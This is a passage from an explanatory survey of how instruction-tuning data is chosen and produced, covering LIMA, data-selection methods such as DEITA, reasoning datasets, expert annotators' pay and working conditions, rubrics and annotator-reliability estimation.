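Zhou and colleagues tested diversity by comparing filtered Stack Exchange data with wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Stack Exchange gave clearly better results, though the researchers acknowledge that the two sites differ in other ways. They tested quality by comparing Stack Exchange answers with and without the filters, and the filtered set scored 0.5 points higher on helpfulness, as graded by ChatGPT. They tested quantity by training on up to 16 times as many filtered Stack Exchange examples, and the score stayed level. However, the extra examples all came from one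 group of forums, so they added limited variety, and ChatGPT's helpfulness grade is a poor measure of whether answers became more accurate.

Zhou and colleagues took their results as support for their superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which format and style to use with people. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough. But a small number being enough wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because a thousand examples may make people like a model's answers even if many more would teach it to solve harder problems.

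### When more demonstrations help

A group that included five of LIMA's authors soon found a case where quantity mattered. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes their method, backtranslation, in which people write the answers and a model writes the prompts. The team fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written demonstrations to guess the prompt from the answer, then used it to write a prompt for each of 502,133 passages of web text.

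Many of the resulting pairs were poor, so a second model graded every pair on a five-point scale. This model was fine-tuned on the same 3,200 demonstrations, but in the normal direction, from instruction to response. After an improved model graded the pairs again, 195,043 scored at least 4 and 41,821 scored at least 4.5.

Adding unfiltered pairs did not improve a 7-billion-parameter model, however many the team used. Adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. The team summarised each dataset by fitting

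$$w=\alpha\log N+C,$$

where $w$ is how often a judge preferred the model's answer to DaVinci003's and $N$ is the number of examples. The slope $\alpha$ was 6.95 for the best filtered pairs and 2.86 for LIMA's data, so each doubling added about 2.4 times as many percentage points. The two slopes cover very different ranges, since LIMA has only 1,000 examples. Even so, this contradicts the view that a few thousand good examples use up what SFT can offer. The web passages also covered far more topics than the extra Stack Exchange answers in LIMA's quantity test, which may explain why more data helped in one experiment and not in the other.

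Both teams relied mainly on judges who said which answer they liked better. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, counted correct answers instead. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on one task at a time, such as grade-school maths, programming or questions that take several steps to answer, with between 100 and about 10,000 examples. Accuracy $P$ grew with the number of examples $D$ approximately as a power law,

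$$P\propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/5}$, or about 1.6. An accuracy of 30 per cent would rise to 48 per cent, and another tenfold increase in examples would raise it to 75 per cent. A third tenfold increase would take it past 100 per cent, so the law can hold only over a limited range.

The team also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and compared it with models given 1,000 examples of the task itself. GPT-4o judged which answers were better.

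| Test | Accuracy, LIMA data | Accuracy, task data | GPT-4o preferred LIMA model | GPT-4o preferred task model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions (SubQA) | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% |

In maths, GPT-4o overwhelmingly preferred the model that was wrong far more often, much as crowd workers had been impressed by models that imitated ChatGPT's style. A preference test can therefore show that SFT has taught the right style but fail to detect most of what further examples could teach. The comparison favours the task data because the training and test problems came from the same dataset, so some of the gain may come from practice with one kind of problem rather than better reasoning in general.

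### How developers measure quality

Zhou and colleagues judged many of LIMA's examples by reading them. This is slow, and they name the mental effort of building such a set as the main limitation of their approach. Developers with hundreds of thousands of candidate examples need measures that a program can compute.

In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) compared several of these measures while developing a selection method called DEITA. They gathered one pool of 300,000 fairly good examples and another of 100,000 poorer and more repetitive ones. They used each measure to choose 6,000 examples, then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them. The scores are from MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the model's answers out of 10.

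| How the 6,000 examples were chosen | Better pool | Poorer pool |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Longest prompts | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Answers with the highest perplexity | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| Longest answers | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| Highest DEITA complexity score | 6.27 | 5.57 |
| Highest DEITA quality score | 6.19 | 5.67 |

Selecting answers with high perplexity, which are more surprising to the model and so might teach it more, mostly picked very short ones. In the poorer pool, choosing the longest answers worked almost as well as using the quality score, and it needs no grader. Long answers may contain more to learn, but judges may also like length for its own sake, as they seem to have done in OpenAI's summarisation study.

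Simply asking ChatGPT to grade each answer did worse than random choice in both pools, although cost limited it to grading only a sixth to a half of the candidates. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT tended to give most examples similar scores. *Instruction Mining* (2023) examined nine indicators together, including length, a reward model's score and the distance between neighbouring examples, and recorded them alongside a measure of loss for each of 129 random subsets.

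Influence estimates ask how training on one example would affect performance on another. Suppose that the model takes one small step of size $\eta$ on a candidate $z$. Its loss $L$ on an example $z'$ of the target task then changes by approximately

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z')\cdot\nabla L(z),$$

where each $\nabla L$ is a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. This measure is closer to what developers care about than length is, but it requires a gradient for every candidate and a good sample of the target task. It also describes a single step, while real training takes many.

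### How DEITA chooses a dataset

DEITA combines complexity, quality and diversity:

1. Take 2,000 examples from Alpaca. Have ChatGPT rewrite each prompt five times, making it harder each time, for instance by adding constraints or reasoning steps.
2. Show ChatGPT all six versions of a prompt together and have it score them. Seeing them side by side helps it to make finer distinctions. Train a small LLaMA model to predict these complexity scores.
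3. Do the same with answers, which ChatGPT rewrites to be more helpful, relevant and detailed. Train another small model to predict the quality scores.
4. Give every example in the pool a complexity score $c$ and a quality score $q$, and sort the pool by $c\times q$.
5. Go down the list. Turn each example into a vector with a language model, and compare it with the nearest example already chosen. Skip it if the two are too similar.
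6. Stop when the set is full.

Suppose that example A scores $5\times4=20$, B scores $4.5\times4=18$ and C scores $3\times5=15$. If B is almost the same request as A, DEITA takes A and C. Step 5 in the paper says to accept an example if its distance from its neighbour is below 0.9. This makes sense only if "distance" here means similarity, since otherwise the rule would favour near-duplicates.

With 6,000 examples selected by DEITA from the better pool, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.46 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 when the examples were chosen at random. LIMA's 1,000 examples gave 4.29, but almost all are single exchanges, and MT-Bench tests longer conversations. DEITA has an advantage on this test because it adds up the scores of all the turns in a conversation, so longer conversations tend to rank higher.

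Liu and colleagues found that 3,000 selected examples worked about as well as the full pool of 300,000. Performance rose as they selected more examples but eventually fell, which they attribute to a limited supply of good examples even in the better pool.

### Random choice, training settings and the length of answers

Later tests showed less benefit from elaborate selection. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) compares published methods that each chose 10,000 examples from very large and varied pools. None consistently beat random choice by more than one percentage point on average, and a few did worse than the worst of five random runs. Five runs are too few to rule out a small advantage. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that methods often lose their advantage when the dataset, the number of examples or the benchmark changes. Selecting the data often costs more than fine-tuning on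 all of it.

Random choice preserves the variety of the pool, while a method that takes only the highest-scoring examples may return thousands that are similar. Selection helps more when the pool contains many bad examples, as with backtranslation, or when the developer knows which tasks matter.

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) describes RDS+, a targeted selection method that picks training examples similar to sample prompts from the target tasks. A Llama 3.1 model trained on 939,000 examples chosen by RDS+, the same number as in the official Tülu 3 set, beat both the official SFT model and models trained on randomly chosen examples. In tests on an older data pool, RDS+ had the clearest lead over random selection when it selected a small share of the data.

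Training settings can also determine which dataset looks better. An earlier team had reported that the 1,000 longest examples in Alpaca were better than LIMA's 1,000. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) repeated the comparison on Llama 2 7B with 16 combinations of learning rate, learning-rate schedule, batch size and number of epochs. The Alpaca examples looked better with at least five of the combinations, and LIMA looked better with at least two.

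The training settings mattered a great deal even when the data stayed the same. When GPT-4o compared two models trained on LIMA with different settings, it preferred one model's answers on 146 of 180 prompts and the other's on 27. The best combinations of settings used 15 epochs, whereas most earlier studies with 1,000 examples had used three. At the common batch size of 128, three epochs over 1,000 examples is about 23 updates, so many comparisons may have tested models that had barely been trained. With the best settings they found, Moon and colleagues also judged the Alpaca examples arguably better. They recommend tuning the settings before judging a dataset.

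In the most recent comparison of simple measures, from October 2026, the ratio of answer length to prompt length predicted an example's usefulness most reliably, and higher ratios were better. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, compared this ratio with total length, the rarity of the words in the answer, and how closely the answer matched the prompt in meaning, using two models and two datasets. For each measure, they sorted the examples, divided them into three groups with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each group.

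They also checked whether the measures selected the same examples. In one dataset, the middle group for closeness of meaning had outperformed the top group, and it contained 49.2 per cent of the examples with the highest length ratios. When they removed those examples, the middle group lost its advantage. Removing the examples closest in meaning hardly changed the results for length ratio.

The measure may succeed partly because of quantity. SFT trains the model mainly to predict answers, so a million tokens contain about 800,000 useful ones if answers are four times as long as prompts, but only 200,000 if the ratio is reversed. The "better" group therefore gives the model more text to learn from. Each result also comes from a single run on a tenth of the data. The clearest differences were in perplexity on held-out examples, while a model judge's scores overlapped heavily. Lower perplexity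 doesn't necessarily mean better answers, since LIMA's answers improved while its held-out perplexity got worse.

### A thousand reasoning examples or a million

Two projects in early 2025 extended LIMA's argument from conversation to reasoning. For *s1* (2025), researchers collected 59,000 questions and kept 1,000. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), they removed questions with obvious faults and then selected for difficulty and diversity, measuring difficulty by the length of a Gemini model's solution. Fine-tuning took about seven GPU-hours, which would cost a few tens of dollars.

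*LIMO* (2025) used 817 examples. According to the survey *Stop Overthinking* (2025), *LIMO* chose difficult, general and varied questions, with solutions that were well organised, explained their steps and had been carefully checked. *LIMO* reports scores of 57.1 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition and 94.8 per cent on MATH, using about 1 per cent as much data as the earlier models in its comparison. It proposes that a few examples can bring out even sophisticated reasoning if the model learned the necessary knowledge in pretraining and the solutions show it how to use that knowledge.

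These conditions make the claim hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on gaps in the pretrained model's knowledge. Comparisons between finished models also mix the effects of the demonstrations and pretraining. A fairer test would be to fine-tune the same pretrained model on each dataset.

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare their own data with LIMO, an updated version of the s1 set and two much larger collections. They report that their data did better across dataset sizes. Performance also rose with the number of examples, and the model trained on all 1.2 million scored 53 per cent on AIME 2025 without reinforcement learning. This counts against the idea that a thousand examples are enough for any model, but a 7-billion-parameter model may need more examples than the 32-billion-parameter s1 model did.

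To build the dataset, the team ran more than 1,000 experiments, most with 31,600 examples, changing one step at a time. Selecting harder questions, or questions that drew longer answers, raised maths and programming scores by 4 to 6 points over random selection, averaged over eight benchmarks.

| What the team compared | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Programming questions from the best 2 sources or the best 16 | 41.3 | 36.4 |
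| Maths answers chosen at random or checked by a GPT model | 41.6 | 40.0 |
| Maths answers by QwQ-32B or by DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 41.6 |

Using fewer sources worked better, even though LIMA's tests had favoured diversity. LIMA had varied the range of prompts while holding quality roughly constant. Here the 16 sources were ranked, so adding more of them meant adding worse questions.

Checking answers did not help either, although it had helped with backtranslation. The answers here came from a capable reasoning model, so there were fewer bad ones to remove than when random web passages were paired with guessed prompts. Checking may also discard hard questions, which such a model often gets wrong. QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on average, so a model that is better at solving problems does not necessarily write better demonstrations.

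Guha and colleagues also found that they could have the teacher answer each question 16 times, instead of using more questions, without losing performance. Developers can therefore enlarge a dataset when good questions are scarce, without having to collect more of them.

### How many demonstrations each purpose needs

Tens or hundreds of examples can be enough to teach format and tone. LIMA's original 1,000 examples were all single exchanges, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. After it was retrained with 30 multi-turn conversations added, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent. In Raghavendra and colleagues' maths and multi-step tasks, formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with more.

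A behaviour that has to be reliable needs more demonstrations. LIMA's training set contained 13 examples of how to handle harmful or hostile requests. The trained model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it was more likely to fail when the intent was implicit. A few examples can teach a model how to refuse without teaching it to recognise every request it should refuse.

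Teaching a skill usually takes thousands of examples, and for hard skills the gains may continue well beyond that. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which covers agents that fix software and work in a computer terminal, Qwen3 8B solved 26.3 per cent of a set of software problems after training on 31,600 examples and 39.7 per cent after 100,000, with no sign of levelling off. The choice of data also mattered. At 10,000 examples, the model was 15 points ahead of one trained on a rival dataset, and at 100,000 it was 5.4 points ahead. Whether such gains are worth the price depends on who writes the answers. Raghavendra, summarising more than 2,000 fine-tuning runs, says further SFT is useful but the data are expensive for the improvement they bring.

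A general assistant needs many skills, and good examples of one may do little to improve another. If each of 100 skills takes 10,000 examples, the total is a million. *Chasing Random* describes the same difficulty in data selection, because following instructions in general can involve a vast range of abilities, and a small selection is likely to miss some.

Amazon's Rufus-Air recipe used 9.01 million examples, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 used an even larger SFT dataset. The approximate counts below are sums of the figures that Yang and colleagues give for each domain.

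| Domain | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| General conversation | 10.6 million |
| Programming, including scientific code | 5.3 million |
| Mathematics, including proofs | 5.2 million |
| Science | 2.7 million |
| Tool use, software engineering and terminal work | 1.8 million |
| Following precise instructions | 790,000 |
| Long documents | 230,000 |
| Safety | 4,000 |

The total is between 26 and 27 million demonstrations. Such numbers are possible because models write nearly all the answers, whereas LIMA's researchers had to write or find theirs. Many demonstrations also share a prompt. The 4.2 million for competitive programming cover only about 165,000 distinct prompts, or roughly 25 solutions per prompt. When a prompt had test cases, NVIDIA kept only solutions whose code passed. Otherwise, it generally kept the longer solutions, assuming they reflected more thorough analysis.

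## Demonstrations and judgements from paid annotators and experts

Hiring people to write demonstrations costs far more than having models write them, and specialists cost the most. Developers still hire many specialists, but they now write fewer answers for models to copy and spend more time setting hard tasks, writing criteria for judging answers and correcting mistakes.

### From recruitment to quality checks

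Developers often buy expert work from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit the workers and run the projects. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the example of a fairly small six-week contract for comparisons that costs about $500,000. The buyer and the vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The work then arrives in weekly batches, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early ones, while both sides are still settling what they want. Specialists in mathematics and programming are in such demand that buyers have to book them weeks ahead.

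Developers need to collect comparisons on a tight schedule because comparisons are most useful when the answers being compared come from a recent version of the model in training. Demonstrations are less urgent because they are used to train a base model, so developers can collect them well before training begins.

Vendors screen workers before giving them tasks. According to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Mercor's applicants have a video interview with an AI interviewer, and the company claims to accept only 1 to 2 per cent of them. The news site Bianet reports that such interviews also measure how people speak, including their pace and how often they say "um", and that some unsuccessful applicants with doctorates could see no pattern in who got hired. A low acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that those accepted are good at the work. Practice assignments test ability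 more directly. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that annotators for an earlier NVIDIA dataset had to take a course and pass practice assignments before joining.

Next, annotators learn what counts as a good answer. For HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of human comparisons, NVIDIA asked people judging code to check that it had enough comments and followed an established style, and asked people judging answers in other languages to mark down any in the wrong language. All annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models.

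On a demonstration project, the annotator writes an answer from scratch or edits a model's draft. Editing is usually faster and keeps the model's wording where it was already good, but an editor may overlook an error that reads well. If contractors hand the work to an AI, the buyer pays expert rates for a model's output. Mercor makes its contractors install time-tracking software partly to prevent this, and it told Mint that it had caught some doing it.

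A buyer can check comparisons by showing the same two answers to several people. NVIDIA had three to five annotators score each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and justify the score in a sentence or two. It discarded a pair if any annotator said that neither answer was valid. Otherwise it kept the three scores that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even these differed by more than 2. It measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa,

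$$\kappa = 1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives the score $i$ and another gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen if they scored independently. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because of the square, a disagreement of four points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of one.

Kappa was very high, between 0.857 and 0.897 for each type of task, partly because of the filtering. Suppose that five annotators give the scores −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. NVIDIA's rule keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records a 2. This leaves hardly any disagreement, although two of the five annotators preferred the other answer. The rule makes sense if those two were careless, but it also removes real differences of opinion.

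This kind of check doesn't work for demonstrations, because two excellent answers may have few words in common. Somebody has to read each answer, and in a specialist subject the reader needs nearly as much expertise as the writer.

### Pay and scale in 2026

Most public figures on pay come from job advertisements or the vendors. The table draws on Mint, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) and Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article that relies largely on Mercor's own pages.

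| Work | Dollars an hour | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, highest rate | 400 | Advertisements, via PYMNTS |
| Physicists, highest rate | 170 | Advertisements, via PYMNTS |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 | Advertisements, via Dagens PS |
| Finance specialists at Mercor | 60–180 | Advertisements, via Dagens PS |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 | Advertisements, via Dagens PS |
| Captioning and rating videos at Mercor | Up to 45 | One worker's account, via Mint |
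| Average at Mercor | 111 | Company claim, via Dagens PS |
| Average AI trainer anywhere | 31 | Mercor's tally from job sites, via Dagens PS |

Rates for similar work also differ between platforms. *The AI Training Rate Card*, the job board AITraining.jobs' own tally for 4 December 2026, gives a median advertised rate in law, medicine and finance of 300 dollars an hour at Surge AI and 24 at Volga Partners. Some workers report earning much less than advertised. Dagens PS also cites a worker who wrote on the review site Trustpilot that a platform had closed their account over alleged cheating, which the worker denied, and left 3,000 dollars of work unpaid.

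Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than 4 million dollars a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about 133 dollars a day each, little more than an hour's pay at the company's average rate, so most of them probably work part-time. Bianet puts Mercor's annualized gross revenue in June 2026 at about 2 billion dollars. If both figures are right, contractors receive roughly three quarters of what AI developers pay Mercor, and an hour of an expert's time costs the developer about 150 dollars.

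This price explains much about how developers use experts. If each answer takes an hour, a set of 1,000 demonstrations like LIMA's would cost about 150,000 dollars, which many companies could afford. At the same rate, NVIDIA's 26 million demonstrations would cost nearly 4 billion dollars.

Working conditions can also affect the data. A communications specialist told Bianet that a client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay when she ran over, while the scoring criteria kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions. This is one person's account, but contractors who lose pay for running over time have a reason not to check doubtful facts. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims, including that it had left contractors unpaid for some of their time and misclassified them.

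### Llama 2 and the shift from writing to comparing

*Llama 2* (2023) describes public SFT datasets as often too uniform and too poor in quality, especially for conversation, so Meta still paid people to write its demonstrations. It stopped after collecting 27,540 examples, having found that tens of thousands were enough for a good result, and trained on them for two epochs. Models trained on different vendors' data sometimes performed very differently.

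Because of these differences, Meta compared the annotators' answers with the fine-tuned model's by hand in 180 examples. The model's answers were often as good. Meta therefore moved much of its annotation effort from writing answers to comparing them, and Lambert notes that Meta then collected comparisons in 14 stages.

Once a model writes as well as its annotators, it learns little from more demonstrations of the same quality. Comparisons can still improve it, because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not have written either. However, Meta's check applied only to the annotators it had hired, and a tax lawyer might still have answered a tax question much better than the model.

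### What experts write instead of answers

According to Lambert, developers now use human writers mainly for prompts and for tasks at the limit of what models can do. Dagens PS describes experts at Mercor writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answers. Such problems are getting harder to write. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who works for Surge AI, has written problems that he believed no model would solve for two years, then seen the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

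Experts also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. A rubric for a letter to a tenant might require it to state the notice period, name the right court and avoid promising an outcome. A model can use the rubric to score any number of attempts at the same task, whereas an answer written by an expert provides only one demonstration.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, shows how these pieces fit together. Reflection trained one model for reasoning and long tasks with tools and another for conversation, safety and following instructions, then combined them by on-policy distillation. Training for both models began with a short SFT stage. The table lists the main sources of the second model's demonstrations and leaves out two small groups.

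| Demonstrations | Share of examples | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with the reasoning model | 58.0% | Public sources, vendors and models | Mostly an earlier version of Beam |
| Using tools with a user | 17.3% | Public sources and vendors | Models |
| Long conversations | 15.1% | Real users at first, then a model playing the user | Models |
| Questions about long documents | 3.8% | Public sources and vendors | An open model |
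| Admitting the limits of its knowledge | 0.9% | Models | An earlier version of Beam |
| The model's identity | 0.5% | People and models | People and models |

Training a model on answers from its own earlier versions is called self-distillation. It works here because filters keep only the better answers. For the long documents, vendors supplied tasks with human-written rubrics. An open model answered each task several times, a judge model scored the open-ended answers against the rubric, and Reflection kept the best answer if its score was high enough. The people who wrote the rubrics helped decide which answers Beam imitated, but they didn't write the answers themselves.

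Some useful demonstrations depend on facts about the model that an outside expert, such as a doctor, doesn't have. To train Beam to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, Reflection sampled an earlier version of the model many times on each question and took examples of declining from the questions it never answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment suggests why the choice of questions matters, since their model learned to guess when its training answers contained facts that were new to it.

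Rubrics also provide rewards during reinforcement learning. Reflection bought instruction-following tasks with an average of about 22 criteria per prompt, and an answer earned a reward only if it met every one. An answer with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each criterion will meet all 22 about a third of the time, and at 99 per cent it will do so about 80 per cent of the time. Reflection found that this strict rule led to more answers that met every criterion than averaging the criteria did. But under this rule a single mistaken criterion can keep every good answer from earning the reward, so an error in a rubric can do more harm than an error in one demonstration.

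Reflection called the tasks it bought from vendors difficult and high-quality, but expensive. It also had models write tasks, including ones to produce reports and spreadsheets, and rubrics. To find weaknesses in the rubrics, it gave some models a task and its rubric and had them try to score well without doing the work. One judge then checked the result against the rubric, and another judged whether it achieved the task's purpose. If the judges disagreed, the rubric probably had a gap.

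Human judgements remained the final measure of conversational quality. Every two weeks, Reflection collected judgements of answers to 200 to 300 prompts, with five annotators for each pair of answers, and used the results to calibrate the automatic judges and the reward model. The judgements had to be recent because what people cared about changed as the model did. With early versions, annotators' preferences depended most on whether an answer covered everything in the request. Later versions did this well, and staying on topic mattered more. Near the end, the automatic judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to the rival model GLM 5.2 in 56.5 per cent of comparisons, and human raters preferred it in 56.3 per cent.

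Reflection also reports that demonstrations affected reinforcement learning from a learned reward, which the controlled experiments in mathematics could not test. When it rewrote the reasoning in its conversational demonstrations to be shorter and less formulaic, the model's score straight after SFT did not change, but the score then rose much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. Reflection does not explain why, and this was one developer's observation in a long series of changes. Still, it is consistent with the finding that a model's score after SFT does not always show how good a starting point it is for reinforcement learning.

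### What specialists add

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference contains 40,476 comparisons, and specialists made 54 per cent of them. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics tasks, experience as a software engineer for code, and fluency in the language for multilingual tasks. The requirements for general tasks were lower. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged answers by 17 models to prompts from real users' conversations, so the experts supplied only the judgements.

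Reward models trained on these comparisons scored 82.4 per cent on RM-Bench and 73.7 per cent on JudgeBench, two tests of how well a model picks the better answer. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA put the improvement over the best earlier reward models at about 10 percentage points. It is hard to say how much of this came from expertise, because the new set is also more than four times as large as its predecessor and has longer conversations on more varied subjects, and the team does not report results for the same comparisons judged by generalists. Agreement was also no higher among science specialists (0.894) than among annotators on general tasks (0.896), although science questions may be harder to judge.

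Wang and colleagues also make an indirect argument for specialists. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have the strongest models and could use them as annotators, yet they still hire specialists. This shows that experienced buyers expect specialists to be worth the money, but it doesn't show how much specialists improve the models.

The choice of vendor may also have affected the scores. Annotators from Scale AI, who handled everything except the non-English tasks, mostly gave firm verdicts. Annotators from the vendor Translated, who handled the non-English tasks, more often gave scores close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged stronger judgements, or that the non-English prompts were easier and produced answers of more similar quality. As with Llama 2, changing vendors may change more than the annotators' level of expertise.

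### Why confident answers mislead annotators

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much different types of error lower the ratings given by annotators without special expertise. Paid crowdworkers rated the overall quality of models' summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A separate group marked ten types of error in the same texts, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusing a reasonable request. Refusals lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors and misreadings of the source text had much less effect, so a reward model trained on overall ratings would learn to penalise them only lightly.

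The team then asked the models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid this instruction from the annotators. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones, which shows that tone affects how many errors people find. Perceived assertiveness also correlated with overall quality ratings (0.68), but this does not prove that annotators reward confidence, because better answers may also sound more confident.

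When the team slipped in answers to the wrong prompt, crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97 per cent of the time, so inattention doesn't explain the result. They did not check the facts thoroughly enough. The "experts" were the study's own authors rather than specialists in the subjects, so their advantage probably came from care and time as much as from knowledge. Ordinary annotators with enough time to look things up may therefore provide some of what a buyer wants from experts.

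The study also gives preliminary evidence that the bias carries over to trained models. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models differed in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of RLHF.

### When experts cannot explain their judgements

Rubrics work best if experts can write down what they look for. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, 2026) tested whether an expert's own description helps a model predict that expert's scores. Nine specialists in language technology and IT scored business proposals on six qualities, from technical validity to market size, then described their background, criteria, and reasoning on a few examples.

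The team tried to make Llama 3.1 8B give the same scores as each expert. They used prompts with and without examples, fine-tuning on a small number of the expert's scores, and model editing, which changes selected weights to insert information. The best method for each expert matched between 23 and 46 per cent of that expert's scores exactly, and no method was best for every expert. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 9 to 46 per cent for one expert, but only from 18 to 22 per cent for another.

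Adding the expert's stated criteria to the model edit lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, compared with using only their background, and by 13 points in the worst case. One possible reason is that experts rely on experience they can't put into words. Another is that they answered the questionnaire after scoring, so their criteria may have been justifications rather than the rules they used. The test sets were small, and model editing is an unusual way to use a rubric, so the result might not hold for a capable judge model given the criteria in its prompt.

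The model also learned to match scores more easily when they depended on what the proposal said than when they required outside knowledge or a value judgement. An expert can write a clear criterion for whether a contract names a court, but will find it harder to write one for whether the contract is wise. When experts disagree because they value different things, averaging their scores may produce a standard that none of them holds.

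### Estimating who is reliable

If some annotators are careful and others are careless, ordinary SFT learns a blend of the two. A developer can reduce the damage by giving more weight to reliable annotators, but must first identify them. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability during training, using only their identity and labels.

The method applies when an annotator chooses one of $K$ fixed labels, such as "toxic", "neutral" or "healthy". It assumes that annotator $i$ either gives the label that the model would predict, with probability $b_i$, or guesses at random. The probability of the label $y$ on the prompt $x$ is then

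$$P(y\mid x,i)=b_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+\frac{1-b_i}{K}.$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the labels and adjusts the model and every $b_i$ together. If $b_i$ is 1 for everyone, this is ordinary SFT. Otherwise, differentiating the loss shows that each label has the same effect on the model as in SFT, multiplied by

$$w=\frac{b_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{b_i\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)+(1-b_i)/K}.$$

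Suppose there are four labels and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 10 per cent. If $b_i$ is 0.9, then $w$ is 0.78, so a trusted annotator can still correct the model. If $b_i$ is 0.1, then $w$ is 0.04 and the label has little effect. The estimate of $b_i$ rises when the model gives the annotator's label a probability above $1/K$ and falls when that probability is below $1/K$. Annotators whose labels fit a pattern the model can learn therefore gain influence.

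Ghiasvand and colleagues fine-tuned small Flan-T5 models on labels from real crowdworkers. In one task, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, ordinary SFT reached 84.7 per cent accuracy and REALM reached 92.4 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for training on the correct labels. Across three datasets with annotators of widely varying quality, REALM beat the best alternative in all 12 comparisons, by 2.9 points on average. On a fourth dataset, where trained raters were about equally good, REALM made no real difference. The team built its training pools from the best and worst annotators, so the benefit would probably be smaller in an ordinary workforce.

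Some of the results with simulated annotators look better than they should. In one setting, one annotator was right 90 per cent of the time and two were right 10 per cent of the time. REALM improved the largest model by an average of 17 points across five benchmarks, including a 50-point gain on a benchmark with only two possible answers. Guessing on that benchmark would be right about half the time, so the two weaker annotators were consistently wrong, and ordinary SFT learned to give mostly wrong answers. Without that benchmark, the average gain falls to 9 points.

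REALM cannot be applied directly to written demonstrations, because a careless writer has no short list of possible answers to pick from at random. It could in principle weight the labels in preference data, where an annotator chooses between two answers, but an annotator with unusual but reasonable tastes might then look unreliable.

### Comparing experts, crowdworkers and models as writers

To find out who should write demonstrations, researchers could give the same prompts to experts, ordinary annotators and a strong model. They would then fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each set of answers, and compare the copies before and after reinforcement learning. Few published experiments seem to come close to this. Most change the prompts along with the answers, or compare only answers written by different models.

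Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022), in *Unnatural Instructions*, had a language model write 64,000 examples from a few human-written ones, then expanded them to about 240,000 by rephrasing. Training on these worked about as well as training on datasets that people had curated, despite many errors. But the prompts also differed, so the result could reflect the number or variety of prompts. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) compares whole datasets from different sources. Different datasets were best for different abilities, and mixtures did best on average. This comparison also does not separate the effect of the writer from that of the prompts.

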